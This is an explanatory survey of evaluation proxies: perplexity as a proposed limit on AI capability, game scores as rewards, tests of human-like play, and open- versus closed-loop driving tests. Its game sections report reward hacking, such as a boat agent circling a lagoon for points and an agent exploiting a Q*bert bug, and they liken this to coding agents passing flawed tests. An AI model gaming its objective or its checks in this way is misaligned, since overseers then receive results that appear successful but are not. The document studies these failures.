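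MAUVE scores depend on the model that converts passages to numbers, the number of groups the passages are sorted into and the number of passages, so figures from different studies are seldom comparable. Because each score describes a whole collection, it cannot identify a bad passage within it. A program that prints stored human documents would score almost perfectly, so MAUVE is also poor at detecting memorisation. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) suggests that this kind of grouping works because it captures grammar and coherence while ignoring surface features. If so, it could miss habits of wording that a reader would notice.

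These studies date from a period when models often became incoherent within a page. Newer models are coherent and differ from people mainly in habits of style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) had versions of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 continue human-written texts, then counted grammatical and rhetorical features in the results. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "leaving the door open", two to five times as often as people did. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. Llama models that had only learned to predict text resembled people more than the versions with further training, so the training that made the models more useful also made their style less human.

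People chatting with a model may not notice that its text differs statistically from human writing. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Fooling someone in a short chat is evidently easier than matching the statistics of human writing.

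### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different use for perplexity, as a measure for setting limits on AI capability. Pachocki published the company's losses on 22 November and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

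Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". The first limit they propose would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs respect it or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it.

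Perplexity is a defensible basis for a limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that models soon reach the top of most tests, whereas loss has remained a useful measure of progress. Perplexity also has an advantage over training computation, the more familiar basis, because a limit on computation would miss the gains from using it more efficiently, which account for much recent progress. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

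Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return and calls loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant, and this can greatly increase its abilities while leaving the pretraining loss unchanged. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

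| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

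OpenAI's curve supports the point. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time must have come from later training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed all of that progress. But loss and capability are still partly linked. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, and the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve belongs to its most capable internal model.

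Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a cap on perplexity might slow progress. He predicts the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and the perplexity of the pretrained model it was built on. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in perplexity. On these figures, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The result may not apply to the leading closed models, and labs facing a cap would probably put more effort into methods it didn't restrict. Halving the pace could still be worth doing, as Ivanov says.

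Kaplan's second objection is that labs could game a limit. Engineers normally train models to lower perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it high. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because human text contains the letter, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A less obvious trick is to flatten a model's probabilities. If a model assigns 90% to the right token and 10% to a wrong one, changing these to 60% and 40% raises the loss on that token from 0.11 to 0.51 nats but leaves the same token on top. An auditor could undo this simple change by rescaling the probabilities. Changes made during training would be harder to detect, and Kaplan thinks labs could use them to avoid a limit while giving up almost nothing, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

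The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. A cap could therefore increase that risk while reducing another. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

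A shared limit would also need a shared way of measuring. Each lab scores its models on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves. Perplexity also depends on how a program cuts text into tokens. If a document of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 10, the model's total loss is about 2,303 nats. If another program cuts the same document into 800 tokens and the total stays the same, the perplexity is almost 18. Dividing the total by the number of characters removes this problem, but labs would still have to agree on the texts. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. One worry is that OpenAI tests on code, which newer models are trained on more of. Ivanov found that, for open models, it made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other texts.

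The two companies agree more than their objections suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan supports sharing loss data. They disagree over how much a limit should depend on loss. Kaplan's figures show that pretraining loss, however well it measures pretraining, was already an invalid measure of a finished model's capability before anyone had a reason to game it. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Labs would have a motive to keep these numbers low too, and Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check them on models the public cannot use.

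## Game score: collecting points and playing like a person

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people have already written. A program that plays a video game, called an agent, has to act, and most games already score the player in points. Researchers often train agents by reinforcement learning with the game score as the reward.

Score became a standard reward because it is exact, takes almost no computation and leaves little room for argument about who did better. Training also needs a great many scores, and a game can supply them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on Atari games by scoring 798 slightly different versions of a network in every round, for ten hours on 400 processors. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out that the major successes of reinforcement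 learning in Go, Dota and StarCraft all came in games where a program could compute the reward.

### The boat that did not race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

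The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing each lap to reach the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored 20% more than human players on average, without having to finish the course.

An illustrative calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a race lasts at most 120 seconds and each target is worth 100 points. A boat that completes the course takes 100 seconds, hits 25 targets and receives 500 points for finishing. A boat in the lagoon hits three targets in each 10-second circle.

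finishing: 25 × 100 + 500 = 3,000 points

circling: (120 / 10) × 3 × 100 = 3,600 points

The reward for finishing would have to exceed 1,100 points to beat circling. If the time limit were 240 seconds, circling would earn 7,200 points and the finishing reward would have to exceed 4,700. With a long enough time limit, a repeatable bonus will exceed any one-off reward.

The score may well have been a valid measure of racing among human players, since nearly all of them would try to complete the course. If so, optimisation made it invalid, because the agent had no such tendency and training favoured whatever earned points. Comparing human players' scores with their finishing times would show whether the score was valid for them, but OpenAI's account does not include that comparison.

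### Points from a fault in the game

The CoastRunners agent played within the rules of the game, but one of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents exploited a bug in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. After completing the first level, the agent jumped between platforms in what looked like random order. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to almost a million, for reasons the researchers do not know.

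The trick was unreliable, and the agent scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. Its average was still 263,242 points, while agents from two other runs of the same method averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Anyone who saw only the averages would have picked the agent that used the trick as by far the best player.

Another agent found a scoring loop that didn't rely on a bug. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so the agent could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

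These results are a success if the objective was a record score, but a failure if it was an agent that could work its way through the game. Similarly, a company gains little from a coding agent that passes tests by exploiting a flaw in them.

Strange play is not always reward hacking. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. They also scored poorly, so stronger optimisation would probably remove the habit, whereas in Q*bert it would probably make an agent better at triggering the bug.

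### Would a better score have fixed the boat?

One reply is that CoastRunners shows only that the researchers chose a bad reward. DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a mistake in reward shaping, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential is a number attached to each situation, such as how far along the course a boat is. In the simplest version, the agent gains points when this number rises and loses them when it falls. A boat that circles the lagoon ends each lap where it began, so its gains and losses cancel and it earns nothing.

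The reply is right for the boat, but a less careful fix could easily have failed. Suppose the researchers had raised the finishing reward in the example above to 1,500 points. Finishing directly would then earn 4,000 points, more than circling. But the boat has 20 seconds to spare, so the agent still wouldn't race properly. It could circle the lagoon twice on its way, collect another 600 points and complete every race late.

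Repairs of this kind also come after someone has noticed the problem. A reward for completing levels would have made the Q*bert bug worthless, but it would not have helped against a bug that skipped levels. A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* suggests that this difficulty is general. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. When an agent may choose any probabilistic policy, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the harmful policies, and useful unhackable proxies do exist when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

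Clark and Amodei suggested ways to rely less on a hand-written reward, such as learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate the agent's play, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. They also noted that with the last approach, an agent that had played many racing games with little penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road does not matter where the stakes are higher.

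### Skilled play and human play

Game studios often want computer-controlled opponents and teammates that seem human. Score is not a valid measure of this, just as a chess program's strength reveals little about its style. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) tested the difference between performing well and seeming human on a simple task, crossing a large map in a commercial 3D game to reach a marked spot. They trained two types of agent, rewarding them for getting closer and for arriving, and penalizing them for dying and for taking time. Both types learned to reach the goal reliably.

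The researchers then showed 60 people pairs of videos and asked which was more likely to show a human player. Judges picked the real person 77% of the time against an agent that received only positions and distances, and 84% of the time against one that also received a coarse depth image. Yet when judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the one with the depth image more human. With 30 judges in each group and a handful of video pairs, the difference between 77% and 84% is weak evidence that the first agent passed more easily for a person. Still, the ranking of two agents may depend on whether judges compare them with each other or with a person.

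Because human judging is slow, Devlin and colleagues also trained classifiers to do it. The best classifier matched the majority judgment on about 85% of the pairs that included a person, but none reliably predicted which of two agents people would find more human. They advise against using these classifiers as a reward, since an agent could learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

Training on recordings of people is a more direct way to get human-like play. In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Spick, Bradley and colleagues (2024) recorded ten people playing the shooting game Doom 2 against one another and used behavioural cloning to train agents on the recordings. They compared one of these agents with agents that had learned from rewards over billions of frames of play. The main comparison was of how fast each player turned the camera, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much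 of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match another. The cloned agent's distance from people was 0.0214, and the reward-trained agents' was 0.1407. People and the cloned agent mostly moved the camera slowly, while the reward-trained agents often turned as fast as they could.

Part of that gap arose because the reward-trained agents had to choose from a fixed set of turning speeds. The gap was also much smaller for changes in turning speed (0.0182 against 0.0243). The reward-trained agents resembled the best human players in where they went on the map, heading for the centre and using its pillars as cover. No human judges took part, so the study does not show which of these similarities a player would notice.

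Score mattered even for the cloned agents. Spick and colleagues chose among versions mainly by the damage each dealt in test matches, which made damage a proxy objective for agents that were meant to resemble people. They didn't choose by how well each version predicted the players' actions, because a "wrong" prediction could still be a sensible move. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki had a similar problem with prediction error in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*. The error kept falling as they trained cloned agents on human play, but the agents' scores hardly improved after the first 10% to 50% of training.

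In *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025) recorded 28 players for 48.6 hours in a two-against-two game where one team tries to plant a bomb. They trained six bots of different sizes to imitate human play, and compared them with the players on statistics such as shots, kills, movement speed and time spent in each part of the map. The measures ranked the bots differently, and the bot the researchers judged best overall was one of the two worst at matching human movement speed.

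Twenty experienced gamers watched 32 clips, each 15 seconds long, half showing people and half showing that bot.

| Verdict | Clips of people | Clips of the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 30% |
| Don't know | 15% | 16% |
| Bot | 25% | 54% |

Justesen and colleagues emphasise that judges took the bot for a human in almost a third of their verdicts. It is fairer to compare this with the 60% for real people, since judges were often unsure about them too. The bot was therefore sometimes convincing but still distinguishable from people. The test didn't include a reward-trained bot, so it doesn't show how much the human recordings helped.

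### Building a waterfall

The BASALT competition, which Shah and colleagues proposed in 2021, removed the score. It used Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. Entrants received recordings of people playing and short descriptions of four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen and lead two animals into it, and build a village house in the local style without damaging the village.

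In the waterfall task, the agent starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and a snowball. Throwing the snowball counts as taking the photograph. Judges consider whether there is a waterfall and how attractive the picture is. A program could check for falling water, but a formula for a scenic view is much harder to write, so the judges watch videos of two agents and decide which did the task better. A rating system similar to those used in chess turns their choices into scores.

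*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the second competition. Two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the winning agent 0.73, a behavioural cloning baseline −0.32 and a random agent −1.35. The winning team combined learned components with hand-written scripts, which the rules allowed, but the organisers mainly wanted to encourage learning from human feedback. They recognised that a leaderboard measures this aim imperfectly, and gave separate prizes for research. One went to a team that had followed the competition's intent closely but scored only −0.36.

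Doing a task well and doing it as a person would are different standards here too. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first competition had a separate prize for the most human-like agent, which the overall winner also won.

Another team trained a reward model to predict which of two clips was better. To save time, the team did not ask people to judge the clips and instead automatically labelled a person's clip as better than an agent's. The model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agents. The model may have learned to tell people from agents without learning what makes a good waterfall.

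Simple counts can give a rough measure of what a player does without using judges. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) uses right mouse clicks to estimate how many blocks a player has placed, and movement key presses to estimate distance travelled. An agent that never right-clicks has almost certainly not built a house. But the researchers warn against optimising these counts, because an agent could exploit them easily, for example by clicking constantly.

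### Recent agents and judges

Newer work tries to keep the skill that rewards produce without the inhuman movements. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) condensed recordings of people into a limited set of short action sequences, then used reinforcement learning to choose which sequence to perform next. The agent could therefore pursue reward only through movements resembling those in the recordings. In the tasks, a simulated hand opened a door, hammered a nail, twirled a pen or moved a ball. Judges easily recognised ordinary reward-trained agents as artificial but struggled to tell the new ones from people. Such an agent could still combine human movements in an order that no person would choose, which may matter more in a long game than in a brief manual task.

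Models are also taking over some of the judging. *PlaySuite* (2026) has them watch videos of play and rate the player's progress on a five-level scale. Six people who rated the same 60 videos were within one level of each other in 93.0% of comparisons. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was within one level of them in 90.4%, but another model was in only 77.3%. These ratings measure how far a player got, not whether the play looked human.

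*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that tests of human-likeness discourage an agent from playing better than a person could, which is the opposite of score's weakness. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) lets any agent try to pass for any other, human or not, with a third agent as the judge. The judge questions the imitator instead of watching a fixed set of clips, so there is no fixed test to memorise. Devlin and colleagues had suggested that such questioning might help judges make finer distinctions. In the paper's experiments, the judges relied partly on stylistic habits that identify a particular model, and asked more science and logic questions than human judges usually do.

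## Driving learned from human drivers

Unlike a video game, driving has no built-in score, but recordings of it are plentiful, so engineers can train a model on them by behavioural cloning. In a simple version, each training example contains a camera image, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the steering angle the driver chose. The proxy objective is the squared difference between that angle and the one the model predicts. Many newer models instead plan a path for the next few seconds, and separate software, called a controller, turns that path into steering and braking.

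### Two ways to test a cloned driver

In open-loop evaluation, the model receives input from a recorded drive, and a program compares its output with what the human driver did. The next input comes from the recording regardless of the model's output. In closed-loop evaluation, usually in a simulator, the model's output moves the car and so determines its next input.

Open-loop tests are fast and repeatable, while closed-loop tests can take hours per model and vary between runs. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests can't measure how errors accumulate, how other road users react, or whether a model can recover from a mistake. Open-loop tests also tend to penalise valid alternatives, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). For example, if the recorded driver waited at a junction and the model takes a gap that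 another careful driver would have taken, the model gets a large error.

A model can do well in an open-loop test without any information about the road. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, cite an earlier study in which a simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best results of the time on nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives. Most cars keep moving in much the same way over a few seconds, so extending their current motion gives a small average error.

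### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake in one of every thousand decisions when tested on recordings. At five decisions a second, a 20-second drive involves 100 decisions. Call the error rate ε and the number of decisions T. If a mistake had no effect on later decisions, the expected number of mistakes per drive would be

εT = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

A mistake changes what the model sees next, which can lead to compounding error. If the model steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the human driver ever was. The recordings contain few examples of that view, so the model is more likely to make another mistake, which may take the car even further from anything in the recordings.

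In the worst case, the model is lost for the rest of the drive after its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short calculation for this case. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding up the expected losses over 100 steps gives about 4.9 mistakes per drive, nearly 50 times as many as before. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general upper bound:

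εT² = 0.001 × 100² = 10

For a drive twice as long, the first formula gives 0.2 and the upper bound is 40. The error rate on recordings is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from it which formula is closer to the truth.

Ross and colleagues also show when the effect of mistakes stays limited. Suppose an expert taking over after any single mistake could recover with an extra penalty of at most u steps' worth of mistakes. The total extra penalty is then at most uεT, which is 0.3 if u is 3. However, ε must now be the model's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, which an open-loop test doesn't measure.

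The quadratic bound takes ε as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead analyses how many recorded drives a model needs, and its result is less discouraging. Training on log-likelihood can limit the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a drive, and this limit need not grow with the length of the drive. A departure can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps grows only in proportion to T rather than T². In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies relatively worse.

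The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that one policy covers every step. Human drivers vary, and they notice things that a model's inputs leave out. Foster and colleagues find that when experts vary, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a cloned driver suffers badly from compounding error.

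### Low error and bad driving

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested how well open-loop error predicts how a model drives. The researchers trained 45 models in CARLA, a driving simulator with towns, traffic and weather. They varied the networks, the training methods and the amount of data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. The models imitated a program that knew the exact map and the position of every vehicle, and they controlled only the steering.

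The researchers tested each model at several points in its training, both on recorded data and on sets of 25 trips through the simulator. They then correlated the error with the share of trips completed, in a town and weather that the training data didn't include. A correlation of 1 would mean that the error predicts success perfectly, and 0 that it has no linear relationship with success. (The signs are omitted, since lower error should go with more success.)

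| Open-loop measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Share of steering angles wrong by more than a set proportion | 0.64 |
| Share of wrong choices among left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Squared error, recordings with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, recordings from three cameras | 0.77 |

Squared error, the usual training loss, was the worst predictor. These correlations cover only the half of the results with the lowest error, and narrowing the range this way tends to weaken a correlation. But developers usually choose among good models, so this is the comparison they need.

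One model crashed on every trip, although another with similar error completed most of them. The crashing model made a brief but large steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error. Timing could matter too. A model that alternates between steering one degree too far left and one degree too far right will wobble, while one that always steers one degree too far left will leave the road, yet both have the same squared error. Codevilla and colleagues tried to account for this by adding up errors over successive moments, but this measure predicted success no better than absolute error.

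Changing the test data helped more than changing the formula. The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side, so their images resembled the view from a car that had veered off course. A model that predicted well on those images could probably also steer back on course.

Waymo, the driverless-car company, ran into the same problem with models for a real car. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained models on about 60 days of continuous human driving. Their basic model used imitation alone. For the full model, they added artificial examples in which they displaced the car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it, and drew a smooth path back. They also penalised the model for hitting things or leaving the road, and switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples to give these penalties more weight.

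On 10,000 recorded examples, the basic model's planned positions were closer to the human driver's than the full model's were. In simulation, the full model drove much better. When the car started off-centre or at an angle on the way into a curve, the basic model recovered in none of 20 trials and the full model recovered in all of them. With a parked car blocking the way, the basic model collided in about half of the trials and the full model in 10%. The full model was not better at everything, and twice got into trouble by trying to pass a slow car too aggressively. It later drove a real car through turns and stop signs.

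Bansal and colleagues also found a shortcut like the pneumonia classifier's. Their models received the car's recent path as an input, and a human driver approaching a stop sign is already slowing down. A model could therefore learn to stop only if the car was already slowing. Such a model would work on recordings but would never stop in closed loop, where it has to start slowing by itself. To prevent this, they hid the past path in half of the training examples, for both the basic model and the full one.

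### Turns that models can plan but not drive

Researchers now compare driving models mainly on NAVSIM, an open-loop test. The model sees one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A program then checks whether the plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, rather than simply measuring its distance from the human's path. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) reported that leading models that score close to human drivers on NAVSIM can't reliably make a simple right-angle turn.

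Gao and colleagues collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct lifelike scenes from recordings of real drives. A model passed a turn if it got through the junction without leaving the road, causing a collision, stalling or missing the turn. Four of the six released models they tested had a NAVSIM score. These four produced successful plans for 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's own turns, under a stricter rule than the simulators used. They passed between 9% and 68% of the simulator turns in closed loop.

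| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Garage, the model with the lowest NAVSIM score, did best on two of the three simulators. Traffic was rarely the problem, since the car hit no other vehicle in about nine of ten failed turns.

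NAVSIM's turns test little of a model's decision-making. In about half of them, the car is already turning when the test begins, so the model only has to continue the turn. In the rest, a plan to go straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds and scores almost as well as a plan to turn. Every test also starts on or near the human driver's path.

Compounding error accounts for some of the failures. Inside junctions, the garage model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and in 12% when the model had driven there itself. But the failing cars didn't first drift into unfamiliar positions, as they do in the usual account. When they made their first bad plan, they were typically 0.23 to 0.52 metres from the human path, closer than the cars that completed their turns, which were typically 0.81 to 0.86 metres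 from it. The models also drifted on straight roads, but most of them steered back. Garage, DrivoR and WA-JEPA completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches as long as a turn on Odyssey.

Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts to find out what distinguished failed turns from successful ones. The first start was 25 metres before the junction. Six others changed that start's position by half a metre, its direction by three degrees or its speed by one metre per second, and the last was 40 metres before the junction. For most models, between 23% and 41% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others.

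It was hard to tell from a car's approach to the junction which starts would fail. Ten metres before the junction, four in five cars were pointing within two degrees of those that would succeed, but two in five of that group later failed. The researchers also paired each failing start with a passing start of the same turn. Before the junction, the failing car was further off in direction in 42% to 63% of pairs, which is close to chance. Five metres into the junction, it was further off in 82%.

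To test whether the error in direction caused the failures, which these comparisons don't establish, the researchers rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction on turns that a model normally passed. The garage model then failed 3 of 17 turns, WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44, and a model that Gao and colleagues had trained failed 5 of 27. Only rotations to one side caused failures, and the side depended on the model. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

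They also tried the reverse on turns that models normally failed. Each time the model made a plan, they rotated it to cancel the car's error in direction, typically by less than two degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued only 3, so the benefit came from turning them the right way. Also correcting the car's sideways position rescued no more turns.

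In these turns the models were close to the human path and had roughly the right plan, but they did not correct a small error in direction strongly enough. Gao and colleagues do not know why. The evidence comes from only a few models, and the correction left about half of the failures unexplained.

Some of WA-JEPA's failures had a different cause. It often drove straight past its turn, and at T-junctions, changing its instruction from left to right moved its plan by less than one degree. In its training data, the images, and often the car's past motion, already showed which way the driver was going, so the model could predict well without using the instruction. But where the car could take more than one road, the instruction may be the only clue to which one to take. When the researchers told the model to go straight on NAVSIM, it still followed the recorded turn in 279 of 300 cases.

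### Learning from the learner's own mistakes

Recordings of good driving contain few mistakes, so adding more recordings may not teach a model to recover from one. Ross and colleagues showed this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. They trained a model to imitate a human expert's steering from recorded laps. The model kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on, because the expert's laps were all much alike.

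Their solution was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with ordinary behavioural cloning. The learner then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the learner on all of them, and repeats the process. With about 1,000 new examples per round, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds.

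DAgger also helped in a version of Super Mario Bros. The demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a cloned player that got stuck against one had no example of how to get free. With DAgger, the player eventually learned how because it had been stuck there during training.

Gao and colleagues used the same idea to teach turning to a lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The original model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. They first retrained 5% of its parameters on recorded human drives and on altered versions with the car displaced, which raised the pass rate to 51%. They then used DAgger. The model drove in AlpaSim while a program with map access labelled each situation with a path back to the lane, and the pass rate rose to 76%. Over both stages, it rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, neither of which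 they used for the training drives.

The second stage also added hand-written rules for speed, but removing them made no clear difference to the turns. Leaving out the situations the model had reached by itself lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the simulator. DAgger therefore explains part of the gain, and more training on human drives might have produced some of the rest.

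Deliberately pushing the car off course during training was less useful. After extra training with these pushes, the model recovered from 23 of 27 new ones, while a version trained equally long without them recovered from 14. But it passed no more ordinary turns than that version on any simulator, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 points lower. It relied more on the route supplied by the simulator, which on Odyssey can be metres away from the correct lane. Artificial displacements had helped ChauffeurNet a great deal, but ChauffeurNet had no other training in recovery, whereas this model had already been trained with DAgger.

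DAgger's main drawback is that every new situation needs a label. A program can provide the labels in a simulator with a good map, but human drivers would have to spend time labelling situations they never drove through. Adversarial imitation, which rewards a learner for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's, also trains on situations the learner encounters but doesn't need these labels.

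### When open-loop gains carry over

Better open-loop predictions do sometimes mean better driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a later Waymo study, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design on up to 447,000 hours of driving and varied only their size and the amount of training. As computing power increased, the open-loop loss fell along a smooth curve, and so did the number of failures in 30-second simulated drives.

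Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weaker links between prediction and driving because they compared models that differed in many ways at once. Codevilla and colleagues varied the network, the data and the loss function, and ChauffeurNet's full model had a different training objective from the basic one. More computing power may improve both prediction and driving in a single design, while a change of design can improve one and worsen the other. If so, open-loop loss is of some use to a team enlarging one model but is a poor basis for choosing between different models.

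The closed-loop measure in the Waymo study was partly a measure of imitation. A drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A model that predicts people better will stay closer to their pace, so the curve alone does not show that collisions fell as quickly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds some support because it measured collisions and departures from the road directly. Its cloned models improved in closed loop with more data, although the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

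A better open-loop metric may also predict driving across different designs. Wang and colleagues collected published results for models tested both on recordings and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. They used rank correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than the size of the differences. Among seven models, distance from the human path had a correlation of only −0.36 with the driving score, which could easily be chance. Among eight models, the NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90. The original version of that score is

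collision × road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where each term is a mark from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road can therefore lose all its points, however closely it resembles the human's.

The progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83, and the collision score only 0.45, probably because nearly all the models scored about 98% or more on collisions. A very cautious model, SafeDrive, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because the version of the driving score they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately.

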